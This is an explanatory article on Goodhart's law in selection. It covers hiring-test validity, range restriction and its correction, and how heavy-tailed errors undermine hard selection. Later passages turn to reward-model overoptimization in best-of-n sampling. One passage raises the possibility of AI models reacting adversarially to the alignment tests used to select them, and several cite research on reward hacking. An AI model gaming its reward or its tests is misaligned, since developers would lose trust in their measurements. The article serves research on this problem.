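# Goodhart's law in selection: how measured traits stop predicting what they were chosen to predict

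## What it means to choose by a measured trait

Under Goodhart's law, a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it to influence events. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy, but the same problem can arise wherever someone chooses among people, animals or machines by a score.

Suppose an employer wants good workers but cannot see on the day of hiring how well each applicant will work over the coming years. The employer gives every applicant the same test and hires those with the highest marks. Good work is the goal, which is the quality the selector wants but cannot observe directly when choosing. The test mark is the measure. The applicants are the candidates, and the new hires are the selected group. If 1,000 people apply and the employer hires 100, the selection ratio is 10%. A smaller ratio means harder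 selection.

Choosing applicants by their test marks works only to the extent that the marks are related to later work. Validity is how well the measure predicts the goal, and researchers usually give it as the correlation between the two among all candidates. With a correlation of 0, the test would be no better than a lottery, and with a correlation of 1, it would rank the applicants in the exact order of their later performance. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods*, consider the ability to predict later performance the most important practical property of a hiring method.

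### The gain from choosing

Validity also tells the employer roughly what the test is worth. Put the measure and the goal on the same kind of scale, with 0 for the candidates' average and 1 for one standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread. If the goal rises with the measure along a straight line, the slope of that line on these scales equals the correlation. A candidate who scores 2 SD above average on a test with validity 0.5 will therefore, on average, be 1 SD above average as a worker. Averaging over everyone the employer hires gives the gain formula:

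average goal among the selected = validity × average standardised score of the selected

Suppose the validity is 0.5, the scores and the goal both follow a normal distribution, and the employer hires the top-scoring 10% of applicants. The cut-off is then 1.28 SD above the mean. The average score above it is the height of the curve at the cut-off, 0.1755, divided by the share chosen, 0.10, or 1.755 SD. Multiplying this by the validity gives an average gain in the goal of 0.88 SD. A worker at that level does better than about 81% of the applicants. An employer who could observe the goal itself and hire the best 10% would gain 1.755 SD, twice as much. With the test, about one hire in six will be a worse worker than the average applicant.

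A validity of 0.5 is generous for a single test. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, give average validities for the common hiring methods, after correcting for error in the ratings of job performance. Applying the gain formula to some of their averages gives these results for an employer who hires the best 10%:

| Hiring method | Average validity | Average gain in the goal |
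|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.74 SD |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.70 SD |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 | 0.54 SD |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 0.33 SD |

Several of these figures are well below those Schmidt and Hunter had published, which were 0.51 for both structured interviews and cognitive ability tests. Employers who combine methods do better. Sackett and colleagues found an average validity of 0.47, close to the running example, across all possible combinations of five common predictors. Validity also varies considerably between settings. In about one setting in ten, the validity of a structured interview falls below 0.18, and choosing the best 10% there would bring a gain of less than a third of an SD.

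The formula depends on three assumptions. The line must stay straight up to the scores of the people hired. The validity must have been estimated on candidates like the present ones. It must also stay the same once the employer starts hiring by the test, and Goodhart's law casts doubt on this last assumption.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s central banks began to steer the money supply to control inflation. Each bank tended to choose, from several definitions of the money supply, the one whose relationship with nominal national income had been steadiest. By 1975 many of those relationships had failed. Goodhart allowed that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have weakened them anyway, but the failures seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that "any observed statistical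 regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". His encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

In his example, the banks had themselves chosen by past record, and the best of several records is usually partly due to luck. Their choice would probably have done somewhat worse afterwards even if nobody had reacted to the new policy.

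The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion slightly earlier. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more "subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell called his evidence mostly anecdotal. In one of his cases, superiors judged police departments by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. These confessions improved the police's figures but made the courts' decisions less just.

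Campbell applied the law to tests as well. In his view, achievement tests may be good indicators of what pupils know as long as teachers teach for general competence, but they lose that value once scores become the goal of teaching. He added in a parenthesis that similar biases surround "the use of objective tests in courses or as entrance examinations", so the idea covered choosing candidates by score from the beginning.

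The best-known wording came later, from the British anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *‘Improving ratings’*, her 1997 paper on the official auditing of universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) points out that she was following a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin. Her example was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more everyone expects them to get one. In her sentence, "target" means the measure that people aim at, so "goal" is a safer word for the quality the selector wants.

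Goodhart treats Strathern's sentence as a restatement of his own, but the wordings make different claims. Goodhart's describes a correlation that weakens under pressure, without giving a cause. For the employer, that means the test's validity falls. Campbell's law attributes the damage to people with a stake in the number and treats it as a matter of degree. It also covers harm to the activity being measured. Applicants might, for example, spend months practicing for the test instead of learning the trade. Strathern's version omits "tend to" and doesn't allow for degrees, so taken literally it means that a hiring test stops being any good as soon as applicants start aiming at it.

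The validities in the table above cannot settle that strong claim. According to Sackett and colleagues, about 80% of the studies behind such estimates tested people who already held the job and who had almost never been hired on the basis of that test. Those people had much less reason than applicants to try for a high score.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) builds on an earlier list by Garrabrant and sorts the possible failures into four kinds. In its basic model, which is close to the employer's position, someone cares about a goal G but can see only a measure M, and accepts every case in which M reaches a threshold c.

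In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus random noise. Applicants with very high marks tend to be both good and lucky on the day, so their work will usually fall short of their marks. A validity of 0.5 means the noise has three times the variance of the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is fairly harmless in the simple case, since the highest scorer still has the highest expected performance. However, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are.

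The extremal variant occurs when selection reaches scores so unusual that the trait no longer relates to the goal as it did in ordinary cases. Height helps in basketball, so a coach who knew only that might recruit the tallest person alive. But Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. The selector may have fitted a simple rule to ordinary cases, where its errors were too small to notice. Or a different process may produce the extreme cases, as when a pituitary disorder caused Wadlow's height.

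Causal failure requires someone to intervene. Suppose the employer gives all applicants a course in test-taking. Part of the old link between marks and work may have come from a general skill that helped with both, and the course changes that skill directly. In a similar example from Manheim and Garrabrant, a teacher trains her pupils in test-taking, and their scores on two different tests will then probably correlate less than before.

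Researchers draw the boundary of this category in different places. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of using an automatic score to choose between AI answers, gives an example in which long answers are often good because informative answers tend to be long. A scoring program may then learn to favour length, and anyone who chooses by its scores gets longer answers that are no better. The paper classifies this as causal. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, it would be a worse case of the regressional kind, because the selector has only chosen between answers without changing anything. The practical difference is small, since according to the paper the two should look much alike in its experiments.

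In the adversarial variant, other people respond to the measure in pursuit of their own aims. To get a job, an applicant can describe herself on a personality questionnaire as more careful than she is, which psychologists call faking. Faking is a form of gaming, which is any way of raising the measure without raising the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish agents who already had conflicting aims from agents whose aims the selector has changed by offering a reward. They call the second situation a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Hiring usually involves some of this effect, because few people had any reason to care about their test score before the employer tied a job to it.

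### Candidates who can react

Regressional and extremal failures can arise from selection alone, whereas causal and adversarial failures require someone to act. Which failures can occur therefore depends largely on whether the candidates can respond to the test. Job applicants can practise, pay for tutoring or lie. Breeders rank dairy bulls by their daughters' milk yield, which the bulls cannot change in response, and an embryo cannot change its genes. Sampled answers cannot respond either. An AI system writes several replies to one question and a scoring program keeps the best, but the scoring does not change the replies.

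Cases of this second sort are useful evidence because they rule out faking and cramming by the candidates. If a measure predicts less well in a cattle herd than it did ten generations ago, there must be another reason. The people around the candidates can still react to the measure, and so can the selectors. A breeder who sells bulls, for example, has an interest in flattering records. Goodhart noted that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by others. A personnel department that has to report the average test mark of its recruits would be in much the same position.

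It is harder to say whether AI models can react to the tests used to select them. A developer may choose between versions of a model by an alignment test, which is meant to show whether the model behaves as its developers intend. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out adversarial effects on the grounds that the models of 2022 were not capable of adversarial strategies. It also warned that its results might stop holding once models became capable of them. Whether a model can react to its test depends on the model, so an answer from 2022 does not carry over to later ones.

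*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* claims that any proxy measure in a competitive social system becomes a target for the people competing, so every such system is susceptible to Goodhart's law. It is plausible that people target the measure wherever the prize is worth having, but a susceptible measure does not necessarily become less valid. If a practice book adds five points to every applicant's score, the ranking and its validity stay the same. Validity falls when some candidates can raise their scores more than others for reasons that have little to do with how well they will work.

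### Disappointing hires and lost validity

An employer might complain that new hires perform worse than their test scores suggested, or that the test predicts performance less well than it used to. These complaints are easy to confuse, but only the second describes a change in the test's validity.

In the running example, the hires averaged 1.755 SD above the mean on the test and 0.88 SD above it on the job. A validity of 0.5 produces exactly this gap even when nothing has gone wrong. The gap would appear again the next year, and no other use of the same marks would have found better workers on average. Validity is lost only when the correlation itself falls. Suppose tutoring firms learned the style of the test, some applicants could afford them, and the validity dropped from 0.5 to 0.3. The top 10% would then average 0.53 SD on the job instead of 0.88, although their test marks might look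 as good as ever.

The name "Goodhart's law" now covers both situations, which causes some of the confusion. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of a statistical relationship under optimisation, yet in their simplest regressional model, selection leaves the relationship among all candidates unchanged. They acknowledge that their categories do not match what Goodhart and the others originally discussed. Goodhart's 1975 sentence fits the tutoring firms well, but not the ordinary shortfall, which any imperfect test would produce the first time it was used.

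To find out which situation it is in, the employer needs to know the test's validity among all candidates before and after the test came into use, which is hard to get. A drop in the average quality of the hires proves little, because the gain formula measures improvement over the candidates' average, so a weaker field of applicants would also lower the quality of the hires. Comparing marks with performance among the hires doesn't help much either. The hires all have high marks, and the correlation is lower in a group that selection has already narrowed, even if the test is as good as before. This effect is called range restriction. To correct for it, the employer would need to know how well the 900 applicants it turned away would have worked, and nobody has a record of that.

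## Why a good test looks weak among the people it selected

An employer who compares its hires' test marks with their later work will often find only a weak relationship. People who doubt tests regularly build an argument on findings of this kind:

1. Among the people admitted, scores barely correlate with success.
2. If the test were valid, scores would correlate clearly with success in that group.
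3. Therefore the test is useless for choosing people.

At a General Medical Council conference in 1973, Sir George Smart argued that A-levels, the British school-leaving exams, were poor predictors because grades correlated weakly with later performance at medical school. McManus, Dewberry and colleagues (2013), in *Construct-level predictive validity of educational attainment and intellectual aptitude tests*, quote him as an example of a mistake that the British psychologist Cyril Burt had described thirty years before Smart spoke. Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge how well an exam selects people by how well it ranks those it has selected.

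The first premise is often true, but the second is false, because selection removes most of the differences in score that a correlation depends on. McManus and colleagues give the extreme case of a medical school where every student entered with three A grades. Grades then cannot predict which students will do better, but an applicant with three E grades would not necessarily have done just as well.

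### How selection lowers a correlation

The running example has a validity of 0.5 and a selection ratio of 10%. Among all applicants, scores and work each have a variance of 1, so the line that predicts work from scores has a slope of 0.5. Scores account for 0.5² = 0.25 of the variance in work, and the other 0.75 comes from everything the test doesn't capture.

All the hires scored above the cut-off of 1.28, and their average is 1.755. In a standard normal distribution, the variance of the scores above a cut-off c is 1 − m(m − c), where m is the average of those scores. For the hires this gives 1 − 1.755 × (1.755 − 1.28), or 0.17, so the SD of their scores is 0.41 instead of 1.

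The prediction line has not moved, and people are still scattered around it as widely as before. But the line now accounts for only 0.25 × 0.17 = 0.04 of the variance in work, out of a total of 0.79. The correlation is the square root of that share, which is 0.23. This is range restriction, and it gets worse as selection gets harder:

| Share hired | SD of scores among the hires | Correlation among the hires |
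|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 1% | 0.31 | 0.18 |

By the gain formula, the employer who hires 1% gets the best workers of the four, yet the test looks weakest among that employer's hires. Chance also affects the observed correlation, which could easily fall anywhere between 0.04 and 0.41 with 100 hires and an expected correlation of 0.23. Animal breeders see the same loss of variance among the animals they keep as parents.

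### Choosing on a sum of two measures

Most selectors combine several measures, which adds another distortion. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) simulates 1,000 applicants to a university that admits the top 20% by the sum of an entrance test score and a school grade. The test and the grade were unrelated among all applicants but correlated at −0.71 among those admitted. The test's correlation with success was 0.57 among all applicants and 0.37 among those admitted.

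The negative correlation arises because an applicant with a poor grade can get in only with a very good test score, and vice versa. Admitted students with lower test scores therefore tend to have better grades, which help them succeed and make the test look less predictive than it is. The −0.71 comes from a single random sample, and the formula for a normal distribution gives about −0.64. Selection can even reverse the sign of the weaker measure's correlation with success. The grade had a validity of 0.20 in the population from which the simulation drew its applicants, but under the same selection rule it should correlate with success at about −0.17 among the admitted, so better grades would appear to predict less success.

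In 1975, the American psychologist Robyn Dawes gave this explanation for the low correlations in graduate admissions. *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* (Huber, Cohen and Staub, 2022) uses professional basketball as an example. Among 540 players in the 2018 NBA season, whose heights ranged from about 1.75 to 2.21 metres, height had no significant correlation with points scored or with an overall measure of a player's contribution. Height still matters in basketball, but shorter players reach the NBA only if they are exceptionally good in other ways.

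Huber and colleagues go further and argue that a correlation near zero among the admitted is evidence in favour of a test. If a useless test had helped people get in, admitted people with high scores would on average be weaker in everything else, so the test would correlate negatively with success. In their simulations, rejecting just 5% of applicants produced this negative correlation. The argument is sound when selectors gave the test weight and the other things they considered do predict success. If the admissions committee collected the scores but ignored them, a correlation near zero would count against the test.

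The effect can be much milder in real admissions than in the simulations. In *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* (2025), Jaehn, Hissbach and colleagues studied the tests that German medical schools combine with school grades. Better school grades went with better results on the more widely used test, with a correlation of 0.28 among everyone who took it and 0.10 among those who reported enrolling in medicine. The test's correlation with the students' self-reported marks in the first two years was 0.18, and correcting for selection raised it only to 0.23.

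### Correcting the correlation

If the employer knows how widely scores varied among all the applicants, it can estimate the validity from the hires alone. Let r be the correlation among the hires, and u the SD of scores among all applicants divided by the SD among the hires. Then:

estimated validity = r·u / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

In the running example, r is 0.23 and u is 1 / 0.41 = 2.43, so the formula gives a corrected correlation of 0.50. Zimmermann and colleagues print u instead of u² under the root, which would give 0.54. *Correct correlations for restriction of range*, a documentation page for the statistical language R, describes the same correction with u².

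The formula works only if the employer chose by this score alone, the prediction line is straight, and people are scattered equally widely around it at every score. The last two assumptions matter a lot when the employer hires 10%, because the calculation extends a line from the top tenth of applicants to the other nine tenths. Burt mentioned the suspicion that such corrections are "armchair magnification".

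When selectors have used a sum, the simple formula corrects too little. In a simulation that Zimmermann and colleagues repeated 1,000 times, the formula underestimated the validity by 0.10 on average when the university admitted 20%, and by 0.14 when it admitted 10%. Three methods that also use the second measure came within 0.03 on average. These results show that selection on a sum can be corrected for when the selectors have recorded everything they added up, although Huber and colleagues knew of no technique that could do so. An admissions committee that reads personal statements and forms an overall impression usually has no such record. Single estimates are also much less reliable than the average. With 10% admitted, the better methods could put the validity more than 0.2 too low or more than 0.1 too high.

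Statistical corrections can greatly change how predictive a measure appears. McManus and colleagues examined 57 correlations from six groups of British medical students and doctors, and found that the average rose from 0.17 to 0.45 after correction. Only part of that increase came from correcting for range restriction, because they also corrected for measurement error in both the selection measures and the later exams. The higher figure applies to an error-free measure of the same trait, so a selector using the actual grades would benefit less than it suggests.

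### The dispute over excessive correction

For decades, researchers who pooled validity studies of hiring tests routinely corrected for range restriction. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued that these corrections had often been far too large, including in their own earlier work.

About 80% of the studies are concurrent, meaning they tested existing workers. Employers had chosen these workers by some other method, such as an interview, so the spread of their test scores should have shrunk only a little. Sackett and colleagues found no correlation above about 0.50 between different kinds of hiring method. If an employer hires the best 10% by a method that correlates at 0.50 with the test, the standard deviation of the test scores drops only from 1 to 0.89. It would drop to 0.41 if the employer hired the best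 10% by the test itself.

Researchers can calculate u only when they have the applicants' scores, which mostly come from the other 20% of studies, but they had applied the average from those studies to all of them. A European review of cognitive ability tests had values of u for 20 of its 120 studies. It applied their average, 1.61, to the whole set, although 78% of the studies were concurrent. Together with a correction for error in the performance ratings, this raised the average correlation from 0.29 to 0.62. A correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.45 when corrected with a u of 1.61, but only 0.33 with a u of 1.12, the value that matches an SD of 0.89.

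Sackett and colleagues recommend against correcting without a sound basis, because the resulting underestimate is probably small. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, replied that range restriction can be substantial in concurrent studies under some conditions. Critics also cite older reviews that found about the same uncorrected correlations in both kinds of study, and infer that selection had narrowed both groups about equally. But the correlations would also be similar if selection had narrowed neither group much.

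In *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection, that correcting some validities but not others biases any comparison between hiring methods. Sackett and colleagues corrected their figure for integrity tests, for example, but not the 0.40 for job knowledge tests. This is a good reason to distrust small differences in their ranking of hiring methods.

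Some evidence from outside hiring suggests caution about corrections. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* (2025) compared existing customers with applicants at two large financial institutions, using the same assessment and the same outcome. The applicants had not been screened by score. Validities did not differ significantly between the two groups, and the usual correction would probably have overstated the customers' validities. These people were dealing with a lender or bank, so the result may not carry over to jobs.

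Both sides accept the formula but disagree about what to put into it. The published validity of cognitive ability tests fell from 0.51 to 0.31 largely because Sackett and colleagues stopped applying a correction to much the same data, so the fall is poor evidence that the tests have got worse.

### Telling appearance from real loss

An employer who suspects a real loss of validity can check whether the prediction line has moved. Selection by score weakens the correlation among the hires but leaves the line in place. If tutoring has cut the test's validity from 0.5 to 0.3 without changing the spread of scores among all applicants, the slope of the line also falls to 0.3, and the correlation among the hires falls from 0.23 to 0.13. If the line shifts down but keeps its slope, scores have probably risen for everyone, as in the earlier case of the practice book.

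This check needs far more data than most employers have. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in slope from 0.5 to 0.3, an employer would need nearly 2,000 hires from before the change and as many from after. An employer that selected on a sum of scores must also include every part of the sum in the calculation. In Zimmermann and colleagues' example, the slope for the test alone would be about 0.47 among the admitted, compared with 0.60 among all applicants, even though the test itself has not changed. The employer also could not tell from a change in slope whether applicants had started faking or the job had changed.

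Better evidence comes from candidates admitted regardless of score. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces sent about 1,000 applicants into pilot training whatever their selection test scores, and those with failing scores did poorly. Zimmermann and colleagues describe a similar study of learner drivers, in which people who had failed the theory test could still take the practical test. The researchers then hid some people's practical test results, as if they had never taken it, and one of the correction methods estimated the theory test's true validity well.

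Ordinary exceptions to the rules are less informative. Meyer, Zimmermann and colleagues (2019), in *Selection and academic success of medical students in Hamburg, Germany*, followed 1,565 students, about half of whom entered through quotas instead of the entrance test. Students admitted by the test did markedly better in their first three terms than those from the waiting list or the quota for foreign students. But these groups differed in much more than their knowledge of science, and students from the quota for excellent school grades also did well. *The Academic Backbone* notes that measuring validity directly would require a medical school to admit a random sample of all its applicants.

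Employers can also compare cohorts, provided they allow for changes in how selective they were. If an employer that used to hire half its applicants now hires 10%, the correlation between test scores and performance among its hires would drop from 0.33 to 0.23 with the same test. The applicants may have changed too. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, analysed 649 validity figures for general mental ability from four periods. The correlations fell sharply over time, with and without correction. In the most extreme comparison, the share of variation in performance that test scores accounted for fell from 42.3% to 2.6%.

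Steel and Fariborzi attribute the fall to rising education. Employers increasingly ask for degrees, so the applicants for a given job have become more alike in ability. In the running example, if the SD of the applicants' scores shrank by a fifth and the prediction line stayed the same, the validity would fall from 0.50 to 0.42. The employer would gain less from testing, even if no applicant had cheated or practised.

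## Selecting harder: how error gathers at the top of a ranking

The gain formula predicts clearly better workers if the employer in the running example hires the top-scoring 1% of applicants instead of the top 10%. That prediction assumes that the relationship between test scores and job performance stays linear even at the highest scores, where there are few people to check it on. Whether it does depends mainly on how often scores contain very large errors and which applicants have them.

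### Skill and luck among the top scorers

It helps to split each score into two parts:

measure = goal + error

The error is everything that raises or lowers the score without changing the goal, such as lucky guesses, a bad night's sleep or a knack for multiple-choice questions. In the simplest case, the error is unrelated to the goal and both follow a normal distribution. If the validity is 0.5 and the goal has an SD of 1 point, the error has an SD of 1.73 points and the scores have an SD of 2 points.

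The best 1% of applicants average 2.67 SD above the mean on the test, or 5.33 points. Their work is only 1.33 points better than average, and the other 4 points are error. That puts them 2.31 SD above average in error and 1.33 SD above average in the goal, so they are more unusual for their luck than for their work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the general formula for this case:

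expected goal above average = score above average × variance of goal / (variance of goal + variance of error)

In the running example the fraction is 1/4, at every score.

Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. If the employer retested the top 1% and their errors had all been luck on the day, their average would fall from 2.67 SD to 0.67 SD, although nobody had become worse. If part of the error was a lasting knack for tests, their second scores would fall less, but their work would be just as disappointing. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

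Harder selection widens the gap between workers' scores and their work. The average shortfall is 0.88 SD for the best 10%, 1.33 SD for the best 1% and 1.68 SD for the best 0.1%. Because the validity is 0.5, the average gain in work quality equals the shortfall at each level. The employer has no reason to stop selecting harder, since doing so still brings in better workers even though they fall further short of their scores.

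### What a few huge errors can do

Suppose a fault in the marking software gives one applicant in a thousand a mark 4 SD above average, whatever their ability. The test's validity is still 0.50 to two decimal places. An employer that hires the top-scoring 10% will hardly notice, because the fault accounts for one hire in a hundred and the average gain drops from 0.88 SD to 0.87. If the employer hires the top 1%, the fault accounts for one hire in ten, and the gain is 1.22 SD instead of 1.33. If it hires the top 0.1%, the fault accounts for nearly every hire, and the gain is less than 0.1 SD.

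The effect of selecting harder depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than exponentially as the value grows. The normal distribution is light-tailed, so when errors are normal, a very high score usually comes from a good candidate who was also lucky. But if errors have a much heavier tail than the goal, it usually comes from an ordinary candidate with a very large error.

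El-Mhamdi and Hoang keep only the share α of candidates with the highest scores and calculate, for several distributions, how the correlation between measure and goal within that group changes as α shrinks. An employer who has narrowed the field to the top 10% and wants the top 1% needs scores that still separate better workers from worse ones inside that 10%. In their weak form of Goodhart's law, the correlation within the top group is close to zero, so selecting harder is useless, while in the strong form it is negative and selecting harder does damage.

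**When the goal and the error are both normal**, the correlation falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. For very small α it is roughly 1 / (ε√(2 ln(1/α))), where ε is the SD of the error divided by the SD of the goal. This is the range restriction described in the previous section. In the running example, the correlation is still about 0.11 within the top one in a million. The line predicting work from scores keeps the same slope, so harder selection always raises the average goal.

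**Bounded goal, exponential error.** Here the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error follows an exponential distribution. This distribution is memoryless, meaning that once an error exceeds a given amount, the expected excess is the same whatever that amount is. When the cut-off is above 1, even the best candidate needs a positive error to reach it, and how far selected candidates score above it doesn't depend on their goal values. The correlation between score and goal among them is therefore exactly zero, and raising the cut-off further doesn't raise their average goal. With a validity of 0.5, this begins when selection is narrowed to the top 43%.

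When the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, a candidate who needed a large error to reach the cut-off will usually have overshot it by a lot. Weaker candidates needed larger errors, so they tend to have the higher scores among those selected, and the correlation between score and goal turns negative. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that it can fall to about −0.5. As selection gets harder still, the average goal value of those selected falls back to what random selection would give.

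The table shows the average gain in the goal, in SD, for tests that all have a validity of 0.5. In the last column, the density of the errors falls with the fifth power of their size.

| Share chosen | Normal goal, normal error | Bounded goal, exponential error | Bounded goal, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 1% | 1.33 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
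| 0.1% | 1.68 | 0.54 | 0.19 |

An employer that hires half its applicants does best with the test whose errors follow a power law, because most of those errors are small and a few huge ones make up much of the variance. The same test is the worst of the three for an employer that hires 1%, so employers can't choose among the tests by validity alone.

The tail of the goal also matters. If the goal and the error both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation within the top group rises towards 1, so the measure works best for finding the most exceptional candidates. If the error has a much heavier tail, the strong form appears, but it can require very hard selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, with a very accurate measure, it began when selecting around one candidate in four million.

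### The 49% rule

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that choosing a share smaller than √(1/validity² − 1) can be counterproductive. The threshold is about 48% at a validity of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. The selector would need a validity of 0.99995 to choose the top 1% safely.

The rule is only an order-of-magnitude estimate for very accurate measures, and it requires a bounded goal with exponential or power-law errors. Applied more widely, it would rule out almost all selection. Below a validity of 0.71 the formula gives a share above 100%, so no hiring test in use would justify rejecting anyone. Even in the exponential case the rule is too strict, because the proof treats the variance of the goal as 1, whereas a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12. With the correct variance and a validity of 0.9, the correlation vanishes at the top 14%, and selecting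 harder than that wastes effort but does no harm.

For normal errors, the paper gives a separate limit, exp(−1/(2ε²)), which is about 12% at a validity of 0.9. Selection doesn't fail at this limit either, since the correlation within the top 12% is still 0.66 and the average value of the goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter.

### When worse candidates get bigger errors

All these results assume that the error is unrelated to the goal, which is often doubtful. For example, a polished but empty job application might fool some readers completely and others not at all, while a solid one gets similar marks from everyone.

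In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the selected candidates' average on the goal falls without limit as the cut-off rises. This happens even though the errors average zero and have the same standard deviation at every level of the goal, because their tail is heavier for worse candidates.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and error are independent. They find that when both are normally distributed, dependence changes the exact values but not the overall result. As long as the goal varies more than the error, the average goal keeps rising with the cut-off, while the correlation within the top group falls to zero. They call this the benign form.

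Their other case is a goal that cannot go below 0, with heavy-tailed errors that tend to be larger when the goal is low. Harder selection then drives the average goal down towards 0. The average falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, because it then takes a worse candidate to produce an error of a given size. Doubling a high cut-off divides the average goal by four if the density of the errors falls with the third power of their size, and by eight if it falls with the fourth. The example is artificial, but it shows that the tail of the errors does not by itself determine how harder selection affects the goal.

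The two papers use "weak" and "strong" differently. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's 2025 paper, the weak form means that the average goal stays below its maximum however hard one selects, and the strong form means that it falls to its minimum. The power-law case in the table is strong by the 2024 definition, because the correlation turns negative. By the 2025 definition it is only weak, because the average goal ends up no lower than it would be under a lottery.

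In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove related results about AI models trained on automatic scores. Developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour, hoping to limit the harm from errors in the scores. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed, and they call the failure catastrophic Goodhart. A model that behaves as before almost all the time, and very rarely produces something with an enormous score, can reach any average score at almost no penalty without becoming more useful.

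They prove matching results for selecting candidates above a cut-off, when the errors are independent of the goal. As the cut-off rises, the selected candidates' average goal value returns to the average for all candidates if the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal. If the errors' tail is light enough, the selected candidates' average rises as far as the goal itself can go.

The assumption that error is independent of the goal matters a great deal, as an example in a footnote to the same paper shows. Suppose the goal is normally distributed, candidates within 1 SD of the average get normal errors with an SD of 2, and everyone else's score is exact. The errors are neither heavy-tailed nor biased. Yet the top 37% by score average 0.74 SD above the mean on the goal, while the top 5% average only 0.34 SD, because most of the very high scores belong to middling candidates. Kwa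 and colleagues say that this average returns to 0 in the limit. It should instead climb back towards 1, because the better candidates within the middling group are still more likely to get very high scores, but it remains below 0.74 even among the top one in a billion.

### Best-of-n sampling

AI developers can select far harder than an employer can, because they can easily generate more candidates. In best-of-n sampling, an AI system writes n answers to a question and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Developers train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, to predict which answer people would prefer. Its score is a proxy objective. Taking the best of 100 answers is about as selective as hiring the top 1% of applicants.

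*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* made the first careful measurement of what happens as n grows. Human judgements are expensive, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judges. The researchers used its verdicts to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then picked answers by the smaller models' scores. The large model's score for the chosen answers, which plays the role of the goal, first rose and then fell. It followed the curve

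gain in true score = d(a − b·d), with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

where a and b depend on the reward model. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, but d grows very slowly with n. If the true score peaked at n = 1,000, it would not return to its starting level under the formula until n was around 50 billion. A developer who generates ten times as many answers as the peak requires therefore loses only a little of the gain, but pays for the extra answers.

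Independent normal errors could not have produced this decline, as the paper points out. Heavy-tailed errors would explain it, so Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by an AI model. The scores mostly looked close to normal, with one ambiguous case. They concluded that the errors probably have light tails but depend on the true quality of the answer. However, their search for the rare texts with the most extreme scores was not thorough enough to rule out heavy tails.

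Later evidence supports their explanation. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. If both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, the average scores decide the contest when n is small, and the spread decides it when n is large. Suppose right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. Accuracy then rises at first and eventually falls towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at around

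n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in SDs)²))

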